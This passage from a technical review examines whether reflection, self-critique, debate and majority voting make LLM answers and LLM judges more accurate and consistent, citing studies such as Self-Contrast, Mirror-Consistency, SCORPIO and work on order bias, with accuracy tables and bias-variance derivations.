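| Right solutions among the four | Reads them and answers | Solves again | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
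| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, the model was less accurate after reading them than when it solved the problem again from scratch. It often repeated one of the wrong answers, but copying may not be the only cause, because reading unrelated solutions from other problems also reduced its accuracy. Reading seemed most useful when exactly one solution was right, since a vote usually misses a single right answer. But reading's gain over solving again was not statistically reliable in that case, and neither was the vote's lead when two or more solutions were right.

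The experiment tested one small model on 60 problems, and its prompt did not ask for pairwise comparisons or a checklist, so Self-Contrast might handle wrong answers better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model can learn something useful from any set of differing answers.

### Does it still work on newer models?

Reasoning models already do some of what Self-Contrast does. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of reasoning models' responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without reasoning training. A separate round of reflection may therefore add less than it did in 2024.

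Their mistakes also tend to be more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. This is a problem for Self-Contrast, which gained almost nothing from comparing similar mistakes. But reasoning also made mistakes much rarer, and Althoubi didn't test varied prompts, which might restore some of the lost diversity.

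Comparing final answers can't expose an error when all the samples for a problem give the same wrong answer. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), the samples agreed unanimously on 10.1% of problems from JEEBench, a set of difficult exam questions, and 46.2% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing Self-Contrast on current reasoning models. One of its baselines, Generative Self-Aggregation, has a model read several of its own answers, work out which is correct, and write a new one if none is. This resembles the second half of Self-Contrast, without the grouping and checklist. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts.

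| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Reflection, one round | 44.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| Reflection, several rounds | 54.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Model picks one of its answers | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Model reads its answers and writes a new one | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

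For each model, the last five methods cost about the same, 10 to 24 times as much as one answer. Reading several answers and writing a new one beat the majority vote with all three models, which supports the general idea behind Self-Contrast. It scored 16 points higher with Gemma but only 3 to 4 points higher, or about two questions out of 50, with the other two.

ODSA adds something closer to Self-Contrast's varied prompts. One copy of the model directs the others, giving each new attempt a different approach and deciding when to compare answers or check a proposed one. Compared with the simpler method of reading several answers, it was 6 points better with DeepSeek, no different with Gemma and 2.7 points worse with GPT-OSS. On such a small test, these results don't show that planned variety makes a reliable difference.

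Variety may help more when it changes how the model solves the problem. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. They took a majority vote over 16 samples, then let eight more attempts overrule it if enough of them agreed on another answer. When the extra attempts were more reasoning by the same model, they rarely overruled the vote. When the model instead wrote eight programs, which the researchers ran, and at least six had to agree, the overrides corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. The experiment can't show whether this gain came from running the code or from approaching the problem differently, but it suggests that asking for a program could be more useful than asking the same model to reason in a slightly different style.

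Ma and Zhang also show that when the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time. Comparing the samples could therefore correct at most 43% of these errors without finding new answers. In the other cases, a method like Self-Contrast would have to produce an answer that none of its starting solutions contained.

Reflection on a single answer, the method Self-Contrast was meant to improve on, now has a mixed record. The most favourable study, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), found significant gains over a single answer on all its benchmarks, and on one group of tasks reflection removed an average of 66% of the errors. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models gained little from added self-correction methods and took much longer to answer. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models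 passed more open-ended tasks after reflecting, but 85% of their failures after reflection were of the same kind as before.

A comparison with one answer also doesn't show whether a vote would have made better use of the extra computation. Mirzaei compared three self-inspection methods with votes that used the same number of generated tokens, on older Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The vote did better in all 18 comparisons, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. At 7 billion parameters, reflection methods that rewrote an answer were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. Mirzaei did not test Self-Contrast, and Zhang and colleagues did not match tokens, so Self-Contrast's advantage over voting has not been tested with equal token counts.

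Some newer methods keep parts of Self-Contrast. In *V1* (2026), a model checks its own solutions in pairs. On hard problems, where a single attempt was right 40.2% of the time, choosing a solution this way raised accuracy to 63.9%. Checking solutions in pairs also worked better than checking them one at a time, which supports the claim that contrast makes evaluation easier. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to combine its own solutions, so that it can give a right answer even when most of them are wrong.

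In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) have a model describe a question from three perspectives and note where each pair diverges before it answers. Their full system, which also uses a separate model to evaluate each attempt, beat direct answering in 19 of 27 combinations of small models and tasks. They compared it only with direct answering, so the gains could come from the many extra model calls rather than the contrast between perspectives.

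## Does reflecting on disagreement make a judge more consistent?

Reflection makes some judges more consistent and others less, and nobody appears to have tested whether it improves consistency more than a simple vote does. In the most direct test, critiquing their own verdicts made two of three judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Debate between copies of one judge usually made verdicts more likely to flip when that order changed. In the one close comparison with voting, which measured accuracy, a judge that reviewed ten of its own verdicts was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a majority vote over the same ten.

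### Self-Contrast for a judge

Researchers tested Self-Contrast on maths and translation, but its steps carry over easily to judging. Suppose a user asks, "How long do I boil an egg for a runny yolk? One sentence, please." Response A is "Boil it for six minutes, then put it in cold water." Response B also gives six minutes, then adds two sentences about egg size and altitude.

1. **Collect verdicts.** The judge compares the responses three times, each time on a different criterion. It picks B for accuracy, because large eggs do take longer, and B for completeness. It picks A for following instructions.
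2. **Find the conflict.** The judge compares its three explanations. Two of them treat B's extra sentences as a strength, while the third treats them as a fault.
3. **Write a checklist.** Did the user limit the length, and does each response respect the limit? Would Response A mislead anyone without the extra detail?
4. **Reread and decide.** B breaks the limit, and six minutes works for an ordinary egg. The judge picks A, although B won on two of the three criteria.

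The checklist is useful here because the judge can count sentences. But the checklist can't determine how much the limit should matter, so the judge might treat the extra sentences as decisive in one run and trivial in another.

This procedure takes five calls, so it is fair to compare it with a majority vote over five runs. If a judge gives its more common verdict in 80% of single runs, two five-run votes disagree 10.9% of the time. The reflective procedure ends in a single call, which is also subject to sampling noise. To be as repeatable as the vote, it would have to give its more common verdict in about 94% of runs. The last step can also bring back order effects unless the judge runs it in both orders.

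### Mirror-Consistency

A vote ignores minority answers once it has counted them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, proposed using them to guide later samples:

1. The model answers the question once, and this answer becomes the first majority.
2. The model answers again, with a checklist in the prompt. The checklist starts out empty.
3. If the new answer differs from the majority so far, the model analyses why and adds a suggestion to the checklist. If the two agree, it skips this step.
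4. The software recounts the votes and returns to step 2 until there are ten answers. The most common one wins.

The answer with the most votes wins, whereas in Self-Contrast the model chooses the winner itself. A minority answer can still influence later samples. In the egg example, one vote for A after two for B could lead the judge to add "count the sentences" to the checklist, and every later vote would take that item into account.

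Huang, Ma and colleagues tested Mirror-Consistency on two sets of maths word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), and calculations with dates, none of which involve judging. The method makes up to 19 calls, ten for answers and up to nine for reflections, so they compared it with a vote over 20 samples. Across four models and four tasks, Mirror-Consistency was more accurate in 11 cases, tied in two and was less accurate in three. The average gain was 0.75 percentage points. Most of it came from Qwen-turbo, which gained 1.9 points, while the two Llama 3 models gained 0.2 and 0.1.

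The effect on confidence estimates was clearer. Huang, Ma and colleagues used the share of samples that agreed with the majority as a measure of confidence. If this measure is well calibrated, answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

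where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total. On GSM8K, the error fell from 0.081 with ordinary voting to 0.039 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.154 to 0.102 for Qwen-turbo. On SVAMP it fell from 0.196 to 0.103 for Qwen-turbo but barely changed for GPT-3.5.

The improvement in calibration probably came partly from samples agreeing less. On SVAMP, Qwen-turbo's calibration error fell by 9.3 points while its accuracy rose by 3.9. If the model was overconfident throughout, the average agreement among its samples must have dropped by about 5 points. For a judge, lower agreement could make a split vote a better warning that a verdict is doubtful, but individual verdicts would vary more.

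The study didn't rerun the whole procedure, so it is unknown whether the final answer would be more repeatable. The checklist depends on which answers happen to come first, so one bad early suggestion could affect every later vote. The method is also slower than voting because the answers have to be generated one after another.

### The dispute over self-correction

The main objection to reflection comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and tried again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

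Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues found three problems with that evidence:

- **Access to the answers.** Some experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from spoiling a right answer.
- **Unequal cost.** Some compared a method that used many responses with a baseline that used fewer.
- **A weak first prompt.** In one writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. With clearer instructions from the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

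They also question why a model that can recognise the right answer wouldn't give it the first time. Checking may be easier than solving, or a second look may give the model more text to reason with. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) make the second argument in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, and blame the earlier failures on leading prompts and random sampling. In one of their examples, a model correctly says that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. It switches to a tropical forest when prompted to "find problems" with this answer, but keeps the right answer when asked neutrally to verify it.

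Their results show that a neutral prompt can prevent harm, but the benefit is small. With temperature 0 and a neutral prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.9% to 76.5% at best, or about seven questions out of 1,221. Huang, Chen and colleagues, whose paper has the opposite title, had found a similarly small change with one of their own prompts. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answers on GSM8K, its accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0% after one round of review and stayed there after a second, a difference of one question out of 200.

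Part of the difficulty is that models don't always act on criticism, even when it is correct. In their paper on *Mirror*, a separate method despite the similar name, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) told models when their answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 changed its answer only 65.6% of the time and Llama 2 only 51.8%.

In question answering, some studies from 2025 and 2026 found clear gains from giving newer models trained to reason at length an extra round of reflection, while others found almost none.

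Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, argue that judging may be different because a biased judge often has the knowledge to evaluate the responses fairly but doesn't use it unless prompted. If they are right, a critique could help without requiring the model to solve a problem it had failed to solve before.

### Judges that review their own verdicts

In the simplest form of reflection, a judge checks one of its own verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried this with six models on 534 items, mostly yes-or-no decisions about whether an output was harmful or otherwise undesirable. Each model received the original task with its own explanation and verdict, and was told to correct any errors.

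Biskupski and Kleber found that accuracy fell after the review for nearly every combination of model and prompt. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 on average, and the smallest models lost the most. The study doesn't show how the review affected consistency, because they tested consistency only before it. In that test, the best judges already agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time across five runs.

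*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) comes closer to Self-Contrast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged each of 350 JudgeBench pairs ten times, using a prompt that told it to first explain the topic to a beginner. It then read all ten outputs, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and gave a final verdict.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.6% |
| Explain to a beginner, one run | 74.0% |
| The same, with self-critique in the same call | 70.4% |
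| Explain to a beginner, majority of ten | 77.7% |
| Explain to a beginner, critique of ten | 78.6% |

The critique uses about as much output as one or two extra votes, so comparing the last two rows is nearly fair. They differ by three items out of 350, which could easily be chance. The better prompt accounts for two thirds of the total improvement without any reflection on disagreement.

Morandi also reports that the critique and the vote disagreed on 24 items, with the critique right on 18 and the vote on 6, which would put the critique 12 items ahead rather than three. The critique gave no readable verdict on about five items, but the figures wouldn't match even if the vote got all of those right. The three-item lead is safer to rely on because a repeat on 100 items with three random seeds gave a similar gap (78.0% against 77.4%).

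A critique can help only if it overrules the majority when the majority is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions, and when they disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. An LLM that decided when to overrule the majority did more harm than good, but a small classifier trained on the debate logs was right in 81.2% of its overrides. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection made a model less likely to follow the majority of the candidate answers it read, which reduced accuracy when most of those answers were right. Both results are about answering questions, but a judge reviewing its own votes faces the same problem.

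Yin and colleagues measured consistency as well as accuracy. A judge gave a verdict, critiqued it for a named bias, such as a preference for one position, and then decided again. They compared this with warning the judge about the bias beforehand. The table shows how often verdicts on 500 pairs stayed the same when the order within each pair was swapped, and the average accuracy on tests of six other biases.

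| Judge | Order agreement: standard | Order agreement: warning | Order agreement: critique | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: warning | Accuracy: critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 85.7% | 88.0% |

Critique made Claude and Gemma more consistent by about 4 points each and GPT-OSS less consistent by 1.8 points. The drop for GPT-OSS may be noise, since the paper's three measurements of Claude with self-critique vary by 1.4 points, from 91.2% to 92.6%.

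For order flips, however, pooling the verdicts from both orders is simpler than self-critique, which still left 8–22% of verdicts dependent on order.

Accuracy rose for all three judges on all six of the other tests, which is a better result than Biskupski and Kleber's. But in three of these tests, the misleading feature was always in the wrong answer. In the authority test, for example, only wrong answers had invented citations. A judge told to watch for citations could score better by marking down every answer that has them, even though real citations often support a correct answer.

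A critique that didn't name the bias would be less prone to this problem. Yin and colleagues tried one on Claude, asking only whether "any systematic bias" had affected the verdict. Order agreement was 93.2%, as high as with the specific critique, but average accuracy rose by 1.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the specific critique.

The authority test also shows a limit of reviewing a verdict afterwards. Of the 106 items Claude initially got wrong, self-critique corrected 28, while a warning in the original prompt corrected 62. During the critique, Claude often identified a citation as fake but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This fits the idea that the judge has the necessary knowledge, but shows that a critique won't always make it use that knowledge.

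*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that a reflection prompt reduced judging biases, by up to 10% on preference data and up to 16% on factual questions. The prompt worked especially well for models trained to reason. But phrases that only sounded like reasoning could influence those models' verdicts, so a judge that rereads its own explanation might give it too much weight.

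None of these studies measured how often the whole reflective procedure gives the same verdict when rerun unchanged, or compared that rate with the rate for a vote using the same number of calls.

### Debate between copies of one judge

In a debate, several copies of a model read one another's arguments before reaching a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested a debate method called ChatEval on two Qwen3 judges. Each copy had a role, such as critic or scientist. The table shows how often verdicts conflicted when the responses swapped places.

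| Judge | Easy: alone | Easy: debate | Hard: alone | Hard: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Debate increased conflicts in three of the four cases. The exception, Qwen3-30B, seems to depend on a weak baseline. Its 64.9% conflict rate matches its result when it gave only a verdict, whereas having it explain first in a single call produced conflicts on 41.3% of hard pairs. A single explanation was therefore more consistent than a debate and used less compute.

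The debate experiment also tested one round instead of two, a different set of roles, and having the copies speak at the same time. Every version was less consistent than the judge alone. Combining verdicts from three different models did better, reducing conflicts by 2–13% relative to the best member of each panel. The debate experiment didn't measure accuracy or include a vote among copies of the same judge.

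Debate may introduce new disagreement. Copies of a model with different roles may apply different criteria, and some set-ups encourage conflict directly. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), for example, the prompt encourages a critic to disagree with the first judge, whether or not that judge's verdict was right.

In studies comparing debate with voting on answering tasks, voting usually explains debate's benefit. Huang, Chen and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds, which takes nine responses. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of debate's gains to voting over several answers. In that paper's tests, voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across tasks from 72.1% to 76.9%.

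### Judges that reason before deciding

A model trained to reason can reconsider its view before giving a verdict, so some reflection happens within one call. Jayarao and colleagues found that switching on Qwen 3's thinking mode greatly improved accuracy, and they also measured order flips. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average flip rate across four categories fell from 16.6% to 8.7% with thinking on.

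Fewer flips could mean that the judge was right more often in both orders, or just that it repeated the same mistakes. Their figures allow a rough check. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders and $f$ is its order flip rate, each flip produces one right verdict and one wrong one. The share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders is therefore

$$1 - a - \frac{f}{2}$$

The table applies this to each category. The results are approximate because the accuracy figures come from the full benchmark and the flip rates come from a sample.

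| Category | Order flips: no thinking | Order flips: thinking | Wrong in both orders: no thinking | Wrong in both orders: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Chat Hard | 27.2% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 3.6% | 11.2% | 2.1% |

Thinking reduced both flips and repeated mistakes on the maths and code pairs in the Reasoning category. On Chat Hard, it removed more than half of the repeated mistakes but only about a quarter of the flips. On Safety, it made the judge noticeably more consistent but left most of the repeated mistakes.

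Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with combined immediate verdicts only on accuracy, so it is unknown whether thinking also beats voting on consistency.

The benefit may be smaller for stronger judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off and found that the accuracy gain from reasoning shrank as models grew, because larger models already judged well without it. Increasing a judge's reasoning effort also seems to help less than turning reasoning on. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts became only slightly more consistent when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high.

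## Why can a more consistent judge still be wrong?

A judge becomes more consistent when it gives the same verdict more often, whether or not that verdict is right. Repeated sampling pushes a judge towards the verdict it already gives most often, so accuracy rises on items where that verdict is right and falls on the others. A different model could in principle catch the remaining errors, but current models are often wrong about the same items.

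### Splitting a judge's errors into bias and variance

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can be both consistent and wrong. The paper uses pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The judge misranks a pair if it scores the wrong solution at least as high as the right one.

Let $Z$ be 1 if a run misranks the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the chance that $Z$ is 1. Since $Z$ can only be 0 or 1, $Z^2$ is the same as $Z$. The average of any squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

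$$p = \mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Strictly, $p^2$ is the squared bias. The variance is zero when the judge always ranks the pair the same way, even if that ranking is wrong, but the bias is zero only when the judge is always right.

Two runs rank the pair differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is exactly twice the variance. Repeat-run agreement therefore measures only the variance.

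The table shows what happens when a majority vote over several runs ranks two pairs with the same variance. A single run misranks one pair 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time.

| Votes | Variance, either pair | $p = 0.7$: bias | $p = 0.7$: total error | $p = 0.3$: bias | $p = 0.3$: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.490 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.615 | 0.784 | 0.047 | 0.216 |
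| 9 | 0.089 | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the pair with $p = 0.7$, nine votes raise the chance that two repetitions agree from 58% to 82%, while the chance of a correct ranking falls from 30% to 10%. With unlimited votes, the variance falls to zero and the total error rises from 0.7 to 1, so the judge ranks this pair incorrectly every time.

"Bias" means something slightly different for rankings than for averaged scores. If a judge scores 4 points too high on average, averaging more of its scores leaves that bias unchanged, but averaging can change the bias of a ranking. Suppose a wrong solution's scores average 6 and a right solution's average 7, both with a standard deviation of 2. One run misranks the pair about 36% of the time, but the means of 20 runs misrank it only about 6% of the time, so both bias and variance shrink. If the wrong solution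 averages 7 and the right one 6, averaging 20 runs raises the error rate from 64% to 94%.

### What extra scoring did and didn't fix

Buvanesh and colleagues measured both kinds of error while two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, ranked their own solutions to problems from a maths competition, a coding benchmark and a collection of puzzles. For each problem, the model wrote 128 solutions and then scored them. The researchers repeated the scoring procedure 20 times to estimate $p$ for every pair. This judging task is unusual because the judge wrote every solution itself and each solution is objectively right or wrong.

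Their scoring method is called SCORPIO, short for Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions:

1. Shuffle the 128 solutions and split them into groups of four.
2. Show the model one group at a time and have it score all four solutions in a single call.
3. Repeat with new random groups.
4. Average each solution's scores and choose the solution with the highest average.

One round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring each solution separately. Each call is longer, but the model can compare solutions directly.

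As the models used more compute for scoring, the variance generally fell, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, the variance fell by 19–28% and the bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the remaining error. Extrapolating the variance curve to unlimited rounds, the researchers estimate that this share would reach 91–99%.

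The amount of error that remains matters more than the extrapolated share due to bias. With unlimited independent rounds, the procedure would rank a pair the same way every time unless the two solutions had exactly the same expected score. Variance would then almost disappear, and bias would make up nearly all of the remaining error, however small that error was. The remaining error was substantial after 20 rounds, when Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of pairs in maths and 23% in coding.

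SCORPIO did reduce errors on maths and puzzles compared with two other methods. One scores each solution separately. The other, V1, compares solutions in pairs and tends to match solutions with similar scores. SCORPIO's best accuracy on these tasks was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the better method's, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17–41% lower cost. On coding, all the methods reached similar accuracy.

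The comparison with V1 gives a small example of how a more consistent judge can be less correct. V1's rankings varied more between repetitions than SCORPIO's, probably because close comparisons are harder, but V1 had the lower bias on the coding problems. Similarly, scoring eight solutions at a time reduced the variance faster than scoring four, but it increased the bias on coding.

One maths problem shows why comparing solutions can help when repetition can't. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy some equations. Two sets of numbers satisfy them, with products of 576 and 1/576, so the correct answer is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave 1/576, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer.

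Many of the wrong solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. When GPT-OSS-20B scored one of these solutions alone, it gave a 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 runs, so more runs of the same prompt would just have produced more 10s. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, the model gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs. In one of those groups, the model found that the final answers differed, rechecked the problem and found that the numbers only had to be positive.

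Across the two models and three kinds of problem, SCORPIO still averaged 14.3 points below a perfect selector, which always picks a right solution if the 128 include one. The gap was about 9 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks. In that test too, extra scoring kept reducing the variance after the bias had levelled off.

### Is agreement a sign of correctness?

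Liang and colleagues hypothesize that consistency is almost correctness. This could mean that more consistent judges are more accurate than less consistent ones, or that a single judge is more accurate on the items where its runs agree.

In Tiwari's experiment, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Two small open-weight judges scored each response from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people each scored it once.

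| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with the human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. Its scores typically moved by a fraction of a point between runs but were almost 28 points away from the human average, so averaging more runs could hardly have helped. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct Llama's leniency, but it wouldn't change its low correlation with human scores, which shows that Llama often disagreed with people about which responses were better. On maths questions the correlation was only 0.026, compared with 0.506 for Qwen.

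The average correlation between two human raters was 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of quality, so disagreement among them doesn't explain these results. Using GPT-2 may have made the judges look worse than they would on a typical benchmark. If nearly all its responses were poor, they differed little in quality, which lowers a correlation.

Two judges are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that a judge can agree with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs and still have poor accuracy. Norman and colleagues' results suggest the same. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat-run agreement of 17 judges, yet its verdicts often changed with the order of the responses.

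Agreement within one judge also seems to be a weak sign that its scores are correct. In Lail and Markham's study, the spread of a judge's scores only weakly predicted error. A more striking result comes from question answering. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times, with four options per question. The table groups the questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

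| Share giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: that answer is right | Llama 3 8B: that answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement among Qwen's samples was a useful sign that an answer was right, although such answers were still wrong almost half the time. Agreement among Llama's samples didn't indicate correctness. A single Llama sample was right only 27.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, so Llama's samples may have agreed mainly because the model tended to choose plausible wrong options.

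The models' token probabilities didn't identify the right samples either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave that sample's answer letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. When samples for the same question disagreed, the models were no more confident in the right ones than in the wrong ones. A judge that reasons before its verdict could have the same problem.

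Sometimes there is no agreed right verdict. The *Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compared 26 LLM judges with three human examiners on 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. Three leading LLM judges agreed with each other much more than the examiners did (alpha of 0.77 against 0.36). This might suggest that the models were better graders.

But the whole difference came from one question. On the ten answers to the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The remaining question produced answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the official grading rules don't cover that case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently gave scores as low as the strict examiner.

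The result shows how a panel can look more reliable by leaving out a view that qualified people hold. Choosing judges for their agreement with the average examiner would make that omission more likely, because it would filter out any judge that shared the strict reading. Only a handful of answers were in dispute, and a single examiner held the minority view, so the result doesn't show how LLM judges handle legal disputes in general.

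### When a majority vote lowers accuracy

The clearest evidence that voting can do harm comes from models answering questions, not judging. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right on a share $\pi$ of the problems, then

$$\text{accuracy of the vote} \;\rightarrow\; \pi$$

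and no number of extra samples can raise it further. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, accuracy falls to zero, even as it becomes almost certain that at least one sample is right.

In a test on 500 competition maths problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters generated 256 samples per problem. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although at least one sample was right on 88% of the problems.

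Voting worked as well as it did because the wrong answers varied. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it won without a majority because the rest of the samples were split among many different wrong answers. A pairwise judge that can't call ties has only one possible wrong verdict, so its wrong votes can't be split. If such a judge had the same chance of being right on each item as the model had on each of these problems, voting would reduce its accuracy from 27% to 20%.

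Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples, compared with taking one, lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the science questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 20% of the time and two others 40% of the time, and the right answer is its most common answer only on those two. A single sample is right 28% of the time on average. With unlimited votes, the model gets the three questions wrong and the two right, so its accuracy is 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the three questions but raises it by 60 points on each of the other two.

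Overall accuracy can therefore hide a lot of harm. This may not matter much for a benchmark average, but it matters more if someone uses each result separately, for example as training data, because the vote makes wrong answers look well supported.

Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide which questions needed a full vote. The model answered each question eight times and stopped if at least six answers matched. If not, it took a full vote over 64 answers. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of that from using the full vote on every question. The rule used fewer samples, but it didn't identify the questions that the vote would get wrong.

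A vote can also do harm because it includes too few samples. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over five samples with a single answer at temperature 0, using models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer on maths problems. It tested eight combinations of model, numerical precision and benchmark. The vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3–10.5% of problems, and a wrong answer with a right one on 4–12.5%. Overall accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations and fell in the other from 12.5% to 9.5%, a net loss of six problems out of 200.

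In 80–90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. Because these votes were so close, many of the errors could come from sampling noise rather than from a mistake the model repeats in most of its samples. Voting over more samples might correct some of these errors.

All of these models are small, and most of the tests were hard for them. A strong model on easier questions will favour the right answer far more often, so voting should harm fewer items. The closest parallel among LLM judges is GPT-OSS-120B, which lost balanced accuracy in the study by Peng and colleagues when nine votes reinforced its usual mistakes.

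### Can other models supply what resampling can't?

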